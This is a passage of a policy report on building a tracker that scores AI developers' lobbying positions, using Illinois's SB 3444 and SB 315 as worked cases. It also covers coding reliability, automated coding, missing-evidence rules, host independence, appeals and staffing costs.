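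The tracker also needs to measure how often the coders agreed before the third person stepped in. The percentage of matching codes is a poor measure because coders sometimes agree by chance, especially when most items deserve similar codes. Morio and Manning found that companies' statements on climate lean positive, and AI developers' public statements may well do the same. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

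kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) ÷ (1 - chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 80% of items as positive and 20% as not positive. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items by chance alone. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 - 0.68) ÷ (1 - 0.68) = 0.5, which means they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

For the full five-point scale, the tracker should use an agreement measure that treats a disagreement between +1 and +2 as less serious than one between -2 and +2. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both do this, and alpha also works with more than two coders. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and should draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. If alpha is below 0.667, the staff should rewrite the coding instructions and start again before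 publishing any scores.

### Why ratings of the same company differ

Two trackers with well-trained coders could still reach different results, as agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance performance do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (agencies assessed the same attribute differently), 38% to scope (they covered different attributes) and only 6% to the weights they gave each attribute.

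Rating agencies combine many attributes, so changing a few weights tends to have little effect. An AI tracker combines two scores based on a handful of items, and the two can be at opposite ends of the scale, which is why changing w moved the invented developer's score by 16 points. Weights should therefore matter more for the tracker than they did for the agencies, though measurement and scope will probably cause plenty of disagreement too. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch already differ on whether Meta took a stance on SB 53.

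Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to rate it well on individual attributes. The tracker's coders are likely to have strong opinions about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Removing company names from documents before coding can reduce the effect, although a letter that mentions the company's products or history may still identify it. Coders can also work through one provision for all companies before moving to the next, which makes it harder to form a general impression of one company.

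### What automated coding has achieved

Software could do some of this work, and LobbyMap has provided much of the material for testing it. Morio and Manning trained several language models to read a document, find the pages with evidence, identify the issue and choose one of LobbyMap's five codes. They measured success with the F-score, which combines the share of the software's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. Their best model scored 57.3% on codes, compared with 36.8% for a program that always gave the most common answers. When the model also had to identify exactly the right pages, its score fell to 31.5%. A frequent error was treating a mixed or absent position as support, which would be a serious fault in a tracker that has to interpret carefully worded corporate letters.

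Kolli and colleagues tested newer models in 2025. Their system searches a company's documents for relevant passages, then uses a Qwen3 model to code them.

| Text given to the model | Exactly the right code | Right direction, within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Passage chosen by a human analyst | 34.5% | 67.3% |
| Passages found by the software, depending on the method | 27.3% to 30.9% | 60.0% to 65.5% |

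Random guessing would choose the right code 20% of the time, so the results for exact codes are only modestly better than chance. The results for direction look more useful but are easier to achieve, because a program that always answered +1 would get the direction right for every supportive item. All the percentages are consistent with a test of just 55 items, which would make the gap between the best and worst search methods only two or three items. Kolli and colleagues conclude that the software should help analysts, not replace them.

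They used small models that they could run themselves, with 4 billion parameters in the full system, and found that accuracy improved with size. The most capable models of late 2026 could do considerably better. A tracker can test this by running them on its own double-coded items and calculating alpha between each model's codes and the final human codes.

Other recent work automates parts of the job. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) uses a language model to identify companies' public stances on nine topics, including in 2,088 Facebook posts, and combines the results with Senate lobbying data. Those data consist of spending totals and numbers of lobbyists, so they can't show whether a company lobbied for the position it took in public. *Judging It, Washing It*, by Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, uses language models to score companies' climate disclosures and tests whether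 the scoring holds up when a model rewrites the disclosures to sound greener. An AI developer could polish its lobbying report in the same way with almost no effort. This is another reason to award disclosure points for specific facts, such as a date or a payment, and never for the quality of the explanation.

For now, software is most useful to an AI tracker for finding things. It can search hours of hearing transcripts for a mention of audits, compare two versions of a bill, or alert staff when a company edits a policy page. A person can then check the passage in a minute or two. Using models to code the evidence raises an extra difficulty because the companies being scored make many of the best models. A tracker that used Claude to code Anthropic's letters, or a GPT model to code OpenAI's, would invite suspicion that the model was biased towards its maker. Open models don't entirely solve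 this. Qwen3, for example, comes from Alibaba, which the Future of Life Institute also grades. If a tracker uses models as coders, it should run at least two from different developers, publish where they disagree and have a person make the final decision on every item.

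## Scoring few firms with unclear positions

A scoring method works only if a company has done something the tracker can code. On Illinois's SB 315, the public record shows what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for, but not what Google, Meta or xAI wanted. With only five companies, how the tracker treats those three gaps can affect the ranking as much as the evidence does.

### Two rival bills in Illinois

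Illinois senators considered two very different frontier AI bills in spring 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February, according to the news site PPC Land. The bill would have shielded developers from liability if a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). The other bill, SB 3261, would have required safety and child protection plans and incident reports, and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

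*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261. OpenAI said SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

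By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. SB 3261 had become SB 315, which required annual independent audits, and both companies endorsed it. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces Transformer's account of the written testimony that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer gave the Senate that week. She wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because it helped to harmonise state rules with emerging national standards, and that OpenAI had been silent on the safe harbour.

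That explanation is only partly convincing. The liability shield was SB 3444's central provision, and a company that asks senators to pass a bill is asking for that provision unless it says otherwise. But OpenAI's support for SB 315 was substantive. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support before the Senate vote on 21 May, while other industry groups were attacking the audit clause. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, worried that such changes could disrupt the national standard companies wanted. OpenAI had given harmonisation as its reason for backing SB 3444, yet it supported SB 315 with the audits included.

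The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The day before the House vote, Bos's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) asked a House committee on NetChoice's behalf to oppose the bill or remove the audits. On 5 June, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Illinois to follow Virginia in studying whether qualified auditors and workable standards existed before requiring audits. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had already told colleagues that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* made the same request as CCIA in June. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

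NetChoice's testimony and CCIA's letter both state, in nearly identical sentences, that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for the audits. One group may have copied the other, or both may have used a common draft. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, and Cleland (2026), in a sworn declaration for NetChoice, lists both among its members. This doesn't show that either company wrote the sentence, and a footnote in NetChoice's testimony says that its views don't necessarily represent its members'. A tracker should record both the testimony and the letter but not treat them as independent evidence of Google's or Meta's position.

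CBS News and Shaw Local name OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of SB 315, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index can't show whether those three backed the bill in the last month before the signing, because its researchers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Three rules for missing evidence

Suppose the tracker compares all five companies with an outside standard that includes annual independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic asked senators to pass SB 315, and therefore to keep its audit clause. Both get a code of +2 and a direct score of 100. TechNet, to which both have had ties, objected to the clause. This doesn't lower their scores, because they told the same legislature that they supported the bill, which counts as public dissent.

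There is no direct evidence for Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta each get an association score of 0 because CCIA and NetChoice requested vetoes, and that score carries the 0.1 weight that applies to ordinary members. The calculation excludes TechNet for both companies because the records of their ties to it are too old. xAI has no known association.

| | Leave blank | Treat as neutral | Penalise as non-disclosure |
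|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| xAI | No score | 50 | 0 |
| Google | No overall score; associations 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Meta | No overall score; associations 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Order | Two tied, three unranked | xAI third, Google and Meta joint fourth | Three tied for last |

Treating silence as neutral puts xAI above Google. Both get 50 for their missing direct evidence, but Google's associations lower its score to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45. If the tracker instead gives silent companies a lower direct score, *d*, xAI gets *d* and Google gets 0.9*d*, so xAI stays ahead unless *d* is zero. That order would be defensible if xAI paid nobody, since paying a group that fights audits is worse, but the tracker hasn't established that xAI paid nobody.

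The neutral rule also gives 50 to a company that fought the audit clause in private meetings. Scoring silence as 0 removes that reward, but a company already at 0 could then ask the governor for a veto without lowering its score. Scores would also depend on how thoroughly the tracker's staff had searched. If they never checked the Illinois witness slips, they could give 0 to a company that had filed one in support of the bill.

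A tracker should leave the alignment score blank when it has no direct evidence, and show the association score separately. It shouldn't move an empty cell's weight to other cells, as LobbyMap does. If all the weight moved to associations, Google and Meta would get 0 overall because of association letters they may never have seen. The tracker should count silence in the disclosure score, where a company that doesn't report its position on a major bill loses all 20 points for bill positions.

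For readers who want a number, the tracker can give each silent company a range. Google's direct score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so its overall score could be from 0 to 90. xAI's overall score could be from 0 to 100. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't rank one company above the other on this evidence.

The blank rule leaves three of the five companies without an alignment score on one of the year's most important state AI laws, and some readers will take a blank to mean that a company did nothing wrong. A company that expects a low score can also keep quiet and let its association speak for it. Losing disclosure points gives it some reason not to, but a company that cares only about its alignment score can ignore that loss. The tracker should accept these drawbacks, because the alternative is to publish scores without enough evidence to defend them if a company objects.

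Blanks also need labels, since a missing position can mean several things:

| What the tracker has | Label | Alignment score | Disclosure of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched yet | Not yet checked | Blank | Not yet scored |
| A logged search found nothing | No position found | Blank | No points |
| The company reports no position and no contact with officials | Declared inactive | Blank | Full points, unless evidence contradicts it |
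| The company reports that it told officials it was neutral | Neutral | 50 | Full points |
| A letter makes no clear request | Unclear | 50, from a code of 0 | Full points if the company published it |

A letter with an unclear position is still evidence. For example, CTA (2026), a letter from the Consumer Technology Association to SB 315's Senate sponsor, raises "industry concerns" about a package of AI bills and says the group shares her goal of developing AI safely. It also warns against passing broad regulation at the end of the session without enough deliberation. A coder should look for a specific request to change, delay or defeat SB 315 and enter 0 if there isn't one.

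### What OpenAI told California about SB 53

Trackers can disagree about a company's position even when they have the same document. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 sheet lists "No public stance" for OpenAI on California's SB 53, while the institute's reviewers and AI Lab Watch describe OpenAI as opposing the bill. The disagreement seems to be about how to interpret a letter that OpenAI sent Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025.

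In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) never mentions SB 53 and doesn't ask legislators to reject a bill or the governor to veto one. Lehane praises California's leadership and offers to consider making OpenAI the first company to sign a "California Approach" based on existing safety frameworks. Someone who records only explicit positions on named bills could reasonably enter "no public stance".

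The case for calling it opposition rests on Lehane's request that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements once they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had already agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations. Under his proposal, OpenAI could therefore have met California's requirements through commitments it was already making. The proposal also mentions signing a framework but not following it. Lehane warned that creating a version of California's environmental review law for AI could leave the state lagging behind others.

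Lehane wrote that the EU code had requirements similar to many "being contemplated in California", where SB 53 was then before the legislature. A reader can fairly infer that he wanted to change the bill, but not that he wanted to defeat it. The best code is therefore -1, for accepting new duties only with a change that would weaken them, which would give OpenAI a score of 25. A coder who read the letter as outright opposition would score OpenAI 0, and one who found no stance would leave the score blank or, under the neutral rule, enter 50.

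The entry should say "no bill named; SB 53 inferred" and quote the request, so that readers can disagree with the code. It should also identify the exact document. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's warning about a "patchwork of state rules", but those words aren't in the signed letter and probably come from the web page where OpenAI introduced it. A tracker should save both the letter and the page and code them as one act.

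FLI's sheet also treats TechNet inconsistently. It records TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google DeepMind but not under OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, all of which have had ties to the group. If FLI had checked who belonged to TechNet at the time, it could have applied one rule to all four companies.

### When a company changes its position

OpenAI's record in Illinois needs at least three dated entries:

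| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Could officials still act? | How to use the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Supported SB 3444 | Yes | Score it |
| Mid-May | Disavowed the liability shield and endorsed SB 315 | Yes, before the first floor vote | Score each statement separately |
| 15 July | Praised the enacted law | No | Mainly a benchmark for later lobbying |

The tracker should keep both the April and May entries and show OpenAI's last known position before the governor acted. In April, OpenAI asked senators to pass a bill with a liability shield when they could have done so, and its later disavowal doesn't undo that. But showing only the April position would also be misleading, because OpenAI supported the stronger bill when the Senate voted.

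Support is most useful when officials can still act on it. SB 315 wasn't settled until Pritzker signed it, so CCIA still had a reason to write in June. But the large majorities in both chambers had made a veto less likely, so an endorsement in June would have carried less political risk than one in early May. The tracker can show this by printing the dates of the votes and the signing beside each statement. NPR Illinois reports that Anthropic had representatives at the signing, which the tracker should note but not score.

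Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, as KQED reported, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI describing SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". A scorer would need to find the date of that remark before deciding how much weight to give it.

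Late praise can still limit what a company says next. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections as requirements for the companies with the most capable systems. If OpenAI later opposed an audit clause like Illinois's in another state, it would have to explain the conflict. But Lehane also warns against "policy creep" and says states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI could therefore oppose a state bill requiring officials to test models before release without contradicting the post.

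### How one bill can reorder five companies

On audits alone, OpenAI and Anthropic tie at 100. Suppose the benchmark also says that developers should keep their existing liability for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, so it stays at 100. OpenAI's April testimony gets -2 for supporting the bill, with a weight of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its May testimony has a weight of 1 × 3 = 3 and gets 0, because OpenAI withdrew its support for the liability shield without asking senators to delete it.

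- OpenAI's average code on liability: (-2 × 1.8 + 0 × 3) ÷ 4.8 = -0.75.
- Its liability score: 50 + 25 × -0.75 = 31.25.
- Its average across audits and liability: (100 + 31.25) ÷ 2 = about 66.

A more generous coder could treat the disavowal as opposition to the shield and score it +2, which would give OpenAI an average of about 81. With either score, OpenAI falls behind Anthropic because of one bill.

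Anthropic's lead could disappear just as easily. CBS News reported that late amendments to SB 315's audit clause addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. If Anthropic's written request became public but its effect on the clause was unclear, coders would score the request 0 with a weight of 3. Anthropic's audit score would drop from 100 to about 69, and OpenAI would lead on that provision. A tracker could therefore put either company first by choosing which bills to include. It should publish a rule for selecting bills before the session starts, such as including every frontier AI bill that gets a committee hearing.

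Peer averages are no more stable. In the table of missing-evidence rules, the five companies average 68 if silence is scored as neutral and 40 if it is penalised. If the tracker leaves silent companies blank, the average is 100 but covers only two companies. A 50-point change at one company moves a five-company average by 10 points and a nine-company average by about 5.6. LobbyMap covers 1,000 companies, so the same change would move its average by only 0.05. In a five-company tracker, whether a developer is "above average" depends mostly on which four others are included.

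Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, only 0.01 points separated Z.ai in fifth place from Alibaba Cloud in sixth.

Google and Meta are also hard to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell advertising and many other services, and belong to associations that lobby on all of them. Each association's letters can lower their scores, even if they joined for reasons unrelated to AI. An AI company with fewer memberships is less exposed to this, whatever its position on audits. The tracker should compare direct scores across all the companies, but list associations separately, with the reason for each membership where a company gives one.

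### Chinese developers

The gaps are larger for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found no positions on American or European bills for any of them. Its evidence for DeepSeek and Alibaba is the national standards they helped draft. The December 2025 sheet has no entry for Z.ai.

Like an American federal lobbying report, a list of drafters shows that a company took part but not what it wanted. The standard DeepSeek helped draft covers the safety of training data and models, and the company could have argued for stricter or weaker requirements. A researcher who obtained successive drafts and the company's comments could code its requests in the usual way. Without these documents, the tracker should record "took part, direction unknown" and leave the alignment score blank. It should also note whether the standard is binding.

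Alibaba also shows how association rules can produce strange results. Cleland's list of NetChoice members includes Alibaba.com, Alibaba's online marketplace. If that membership was current in June 2026, NetChoice's veto request would count as indirect lobbying for the whole Alibaba group. Under the neutral rule, Alibaba would then get 45 on SB 315, the same as Google, while DeepSeek would get 50. Neither score would reflect how the two companies try to influence AI rules in China, where most of the known evidence about them comes from.

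A tracker should therefore give Chinese developers their own profiles and keep them out of any ranking based on American bills. If one of them writes to a legislature in the United States or Europe, the tracker should treat its letter as it would one from Google or OpenAI. The tracker will also need staff who can read Chinese standards and consultation documents, or the profiles will stay nearly empty.

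### Publishing profiles instead of a ranking

A ranking is easy to report, and it can embarrass a company near the bottom into changing its behaviour. With two companies tied and three unscored, though, a ranking on SB 315 would give readers very little. A profile can show each company's position and the gaps in the evidence without pretending to know the order:

| Company | Own position on SB 315 | Position of its associations | Audit alignment score | What to find next |
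|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported before the Senate vote | TechNet objected to audits; date of membership unknown | 100, from one item | The audit changes it requested |
| Google | No position found | CCIA and NetChoice asked for a veto | Blank; associations 0 | Witness slips and its messages to CCIA |
| Meta | No position found | CCIA and NetChoice asked for a veto | Blank; associations 0 | Witness slips and its messages to CCIA |
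| OpenAI | Supported before the Senate vote, after backing SB 3444 in April | TechNet objected to audits; date of membership unknown | 100, from one item | The full text of its April testimony |
| xAI | No position found | No association found | Blank | A statement of whether it contacted officials |

Listing firms alphabetically avoids suggesting a ranking. The profile should link every cell to its evidence items and show changes since the previous update, so a reporter can write about OpenAI's change of position without a ranking.

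Profiles take longer to read than a ranking, and some journalists will turn the scores into a ranking anyway. Companies may also feel less pressure if none is ranked last. The tracker could publish a ranking later if it had direct evidence of most companies' positions on several provisions and the order stayed the same under reasonable changes to the weights. Google, Meta and xAI could make a ranking more feasible by stating their positions on the next frontier AI bill before the legislature votes.

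## Who should run the tracker and how companies can answer it

Whoever runs the tracker chooses which bills it covers. As the Illinois example showed, that choice can change how the companies rank even if every letter is coded correctly. Companies will want to know who chose the bills, who pays those people and what they want from legislatures.

### Five kinds of host

| Host | Independence | Expertise | Funding | Staying power |
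|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | Weak on any bill it campaigns for | Strong, because its staff follow the bills | Donors who share its aims | Good while AI law remains its priority |
| University | Good, though researchers take industry money and jobs | Strong on method, weaker on legislatures | Grants lasting a few years | Depends on a few researchers |
| Investor body | Mixed, because members may own shares in scored companies | Strong on company boards, weak on AI law | Members | Good while members stay interested |
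| Specialist non-profit | Good if it refuses money from companies and campaigners | Has to hire it | Foundations, and slow to arrange | Poor at first, better with several donors |
| Public authority | Takes no company money, but answers to politicians the companies lobby | Can demand records if the law allows | Taxes | Good until a new government loses interest |

The best university example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their models. It took a year to produce and appeared in December 2025, 19 months after the previous edition. That gap is tolerable for a study of disclosure habits, but a tracker on a university timetable would have missed everything between the introduction of SB 3444 in Illinois and the signing of SB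 315 five months later.

A public authority could compel companies to hand over letters, which no other host can do, but it would be a poor judge of them. A US agency that graded companies' political positions would probably face a First Amendment lawsuit, and the White House has already taken a side on preemption. An authority is better suited to collecting disclosures for someone else to score.

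Investors and a specialist non-profit can also share the job, as they do on climate. Investors wrote the Global Standard, and InfluenceMap supplies them with scores. This means a company's shareholders don't code its letters, but the separation isn't complete, since two people from the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ sit on InfluenceMap's advisory group.

A specialist non-profit is the best choice to run an AI tracker, provided that it takes no side in the policy debates on which it scores companies. InfluenceMap says it takes no position on government policy, but critics still look for signs that it does. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, notes that InfluenceMap's executive director testified in 2019 before a climate committee of Senate Democrats. Testifying about one's findings isn't lobbying for a bill, but an AI tracker should be more careful because it has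 no equivalent of the UN climate panel's findings to point to. It could offer the same briefing to both parties and decline to say how anyone should vote.

### FLI as scorer and campaigner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the obvious candidate to run the tracker because it has the staff, the evidence and four editions of its index. It also wants particular laws passed. FLI's announcement of the December results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quoted its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". Two months later, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

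FLI and Encode, the youth organisation whose president sits on the review panel, have both worked on measures that the index covers. FLI attacked the White House's preemption order. Encode sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill from the start and campaigns for it. The index doesn't list what either organisation did on the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the EU AI Act, so readers have to search the registers and committee analyses for FLI and Encode as they would for Google.

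FLI does have safeguards. It says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", applied the same search rules to every company, and published the evidence. Averaging also limits each reviewer's influence. If all seven graded a domain, one reviewer who marked a company down a full letter would lower its domain score by only about 0.14.

These safeguards leave three gaps:

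- FLI doesn't define a conflict of interest. Encode's president passed the test, so FLI presumably meant commercial ties and not campaigning.
- Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Encode's president graded the domain that includes lobbying. If she did, she was judging companies partly on whether they had supported her own organisation's bills.
- Averaging seven grades can't correct FLI's own selection of indicators and evidence, because all seven reviewers rely on it.

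FLI's survey already asks companies to state each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company. FLI could close the first gap by publishing the same facts about its own reviewers, along with their work on bills.

None of this shows that FLI's grades are wrong. Lobbying counts for little in its index, so the conflict affects only a small part of the result. If FLI ran the tracker, lobbying would determine the whole score, and a company that scored badly could fairly say that its opponent had graded it. FLI would be more useful supplying evidence for the tracker's staff to check and code.

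### Money, jobs and free software

Two of FLI's funding links involve companies it grades. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Musk's money evidently didn't help xAI's grade, since the index gives it an F. Tallinn's investment is more awkward because Anthropic has the top grade. He isn't on the review panel, and there is no evidence that he influenced it, but FLI should disclose the link next to the grades.

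Universities have a similar problem when their researchers take jobs at the companies they score. Kevin Klyman, one of the leading contributors to the transparency index, started work at Google in October 2025, two months before the index published Google's score. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page and say that the team had finalised every score before he started and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points from the previous edition, so there is no sign of favouritism. But finalising scores before someone's start date is a weak safeguard, because people usually negotiate with an employer for weeks or months before they start. A tracker should remove staff from a company's file on the day they apply for a job there.

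Free use of a company's models is another gift that a host could overlook. The transparency index team built a search tool on Anthropic's Claude and used it to look for evidence about six companies, including Anthropic. People sensibly checked everything the tool found. A tracker that uses a company's model this way should pay the normal price and disclose that it did.

The host could put all this into a one-page policy:

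- It takes no money or free services from scored companies, their executives, their trade associations, or groups that campaign on scored bills.
- No donor provides more than a quarter of its income, and it publishes every donor's name and amount.
- Staff, board members and reviewers don't work for or against any bill the tracker may score.
- Each of them declares jobs, investments, grants and bill campaigns from the past three years, and stays away from any file that a declaration touches.

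The first rule will be expensive, because many of the people who would pay for an AI lobbying tracker also pay for campaigns on AI law or made their money in AI. A host may have to accept a donor who funds both the tracker and such campaigns. If so, it should give the donor no say over the choice of bills, the coding or the publication dates, and it should disclose the connection on the profile pages.

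### Choosing bills before the session

The transparency index team settled what it would measure before it measured anything. It designed the indicators between January and March 2025, sent them to outside reviewers, contacted companies in late April and began scoring in July. A tracker should keep to that order, although it can't list the bills in advance because legislators haven't written them yet. It can publish a rule in December that decides the matter mechanically:

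1. The bill would impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, remove such duties, limit developers' liability, or displace state laws that do any of these.
2. A committee has held a hearing or a vote on it.
3. The host adds the bill within seven days of that event, before anyone codes a company's position.

The first condition has to include bills that developers like. A host that favours regulation will notice audit bills but may overlook liability shields, although one of these, SB 3444, was the most revealing bill of the Illinois session. The second condition excludes the many bills that a legislator introduces and nobody discusses. It would also exclude Anthropic's draft federal bill, which never had a hearing. The tracker can describe such drafts in a company's profile without scoring them.

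Some important measures, such as an executive order, won't meet all the conditions. The host can still add one if two people outside the organisation agree in writing that it meets the first condition, and if the host applies the addition to every company.

### Sending companies the evidence

Existing scorers give companies very different chances to respond:

| Scorer | Before publication | After publication |
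|---|---|---|
| FLI | Sends a survey; describes no company review of draft grades | Describes no appeal |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Sends every company its draft scores and reasons, with a week for a first reply | Publishes the final reports |
| InfluenceMap | Sets no reply period, since profiles change continuously | Accepts online comments at any time |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | Shares drafts over several months | Allows four weeks for an appeal |

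InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* invites anyone to report mistakes or "perceived misinterpretation of data". InfluenceMap reports more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations. But without a deadline, a company may first see a damaging code when a journalist asks about it.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social and environmental records, has the clearest appeals process. Its *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results* requires a company to identify the indicator, supply evidence and explain why it wants a new score. The alliance then gives reasons for taking up the appeal or refusing it. A company can appeal only on the grounds that the alliance overlooked public information or miscalculated the score. Those grounds would be too narrow for a lobbying tracker, because most disputes will be about what a letter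 meant. For instance, OpenAI should be able to challenge the interpretation behind the code of -1 for its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom.

Two weeks is a reasonable reply period. One week is short for a policy team that must consult lawyers, and four weeks would use up most of the 40 days between the Illinois House vote and the governor's signature. The host should send every company its evidence items, proposed codes and the reasons for them on the same day. It should do the same for trade associations, since a code of -2 for a CCIA letter affects the CCIA as well as Google and Meta. When a bill is moving quickly, the host can post a public letter or testimony at once, marked "not yet scored", and code it after the company has replied.

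Replies can change scores a lot. In the transparency index, companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Most of this was probably legitimate, because the index rewards disclosure and the companies were disclosing more. An alignment score shouldn't rise just because a company has a persuasive policy team. The tracker therefore needs to treat replies according to what they contain:

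- A factual correction, such as a wrong date or bill version, changes the entry once staff have confirmed it.
- A document from the time, such as an unpublished letter defending an audit clause, becomes a new evidence item if the company lets the tracker publish it.
- An argument about meaning goes to someone who didn't code the item, who publishes a decision with reasons.
- A new statement of what the company wanted goes into the register of stated positions under its own date. It doesn't count as evidence of what the company asked for a year earlier.

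The tracker should print each company's reply, unedited and up to 300 words, beside the disputed entry. A reader could then see in one place OpenAI's explanation of the Newsom letter, the sentence that led to the code, and the code itself.

Some companies won't answer. The World Benchmarking Alliance counts a company as engaged if it opens the online portal containing its draft, even if it sends nothing back. This makes sense for a company that has no complaints, but it could also make one that read the draft and kept quiet look more cooperative than it was. The tracker can instead record each company as "replied", "opened the draft, no reply" or "didn't open the draft". None of these labels should affect the alignment score.

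### Corrections, versions and open data

For each correction, the log needs the date, the old entry, the new entry, the reason and the effect on the score. For example, a correction to the Future of Life Institute's date for OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act could read: "Changed from 2023 to September 2022. We had used the date of the news report. No change to the code." The host should log errors it finds itself as well as companies' complaints. If a score changes by five points or more, the host should tell any journalist it knows has used the old score.

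Version numbers let readers see whether a score changed because the company did or because the method did. This is hard to work out for the transparency index, whose average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Some companies did stop publishing things they had published before, but the averages don't show how much of the 17-point fall came from companies and how much from the changes to the indicators.

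*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) calls the index's first two editions v1.0 and v1.1, and both used the same 100 indicators. A tracker can number its versions the same way, moving from 1.0 to 1.1 when it adds evidence and to 2.0 when it changes the codes, weights or benchmark. Whenever the method changes, the tracker should rescore the previous year's evidence under the new method so that readers can compare the two years fairly.

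The data should be open enough for a company's lawyer or a hostile academic to rebuild every score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) provides the reports for all 13 companies in the transparency index, including the six that the index team wrote because the companies didn't. The lobbying tracker should publish a spreadsheet of items, codes, weights and calculations, along with saved copies of official documents. It should withhold the names of confidential sources. It should link to press articles and quote them briefly, because the publishers own the text.

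### How much work it would take

If the tracker covers five companies, eight trade associations and 12 bills a year, and finds four items per company and one per association on each bill, it will collect 240 company items (5 × 12 × 4) and 96 association items (8 × 12 × 1). The total of 336 is about 26 per organisation. InfluenceMap's 30,000 items a year for 1,330 companies and associations average about 23 each, so the assumed item counts are at least plausible.

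Each item takes an hour: 20 minutes to save it and match it to a bill version, 15 minutes for each of two coders, and 10 minutes to settle differences and enter the result.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search for companies' positions | 5 × 12 searches × 180 minutes | 180 |
| Search for associations' positions | 8 × 12 searches × 30 minutes | 48 |
| Save and code items | 336 items × 60 minutes | 336 |
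| File and pursue records requests | 24 requests × 180 minutes | 72 |
| Update registers of stated positions | 5 companies × 20 hours | 100 |
| Score disclosure | 5 companies × 12 hours | 60 |
| Handle replies | 5 companies × 2 rounds × 8 hours | 80 |
| Subtotal | | 876 |
| Management, legal checks, corrections and publishing | 40% of the subtotal | 350 |
| Total | | 1,226 |

If a full-time employee works 1,500 hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, this workload is about 0.8 of a full-time post. The number of bills and the minutes per item are the least certain figures. Doubling the bills to 24 raises the total to about 2,120 hours, or 1.4 posts. Doubling the time per item as well raises it to about 3,060 hours, or two posts. Assuming each post costs $150,000 a year, staffing would cost roughly $120,000 to $310,000 a year, before rent, software and any lawsuit.

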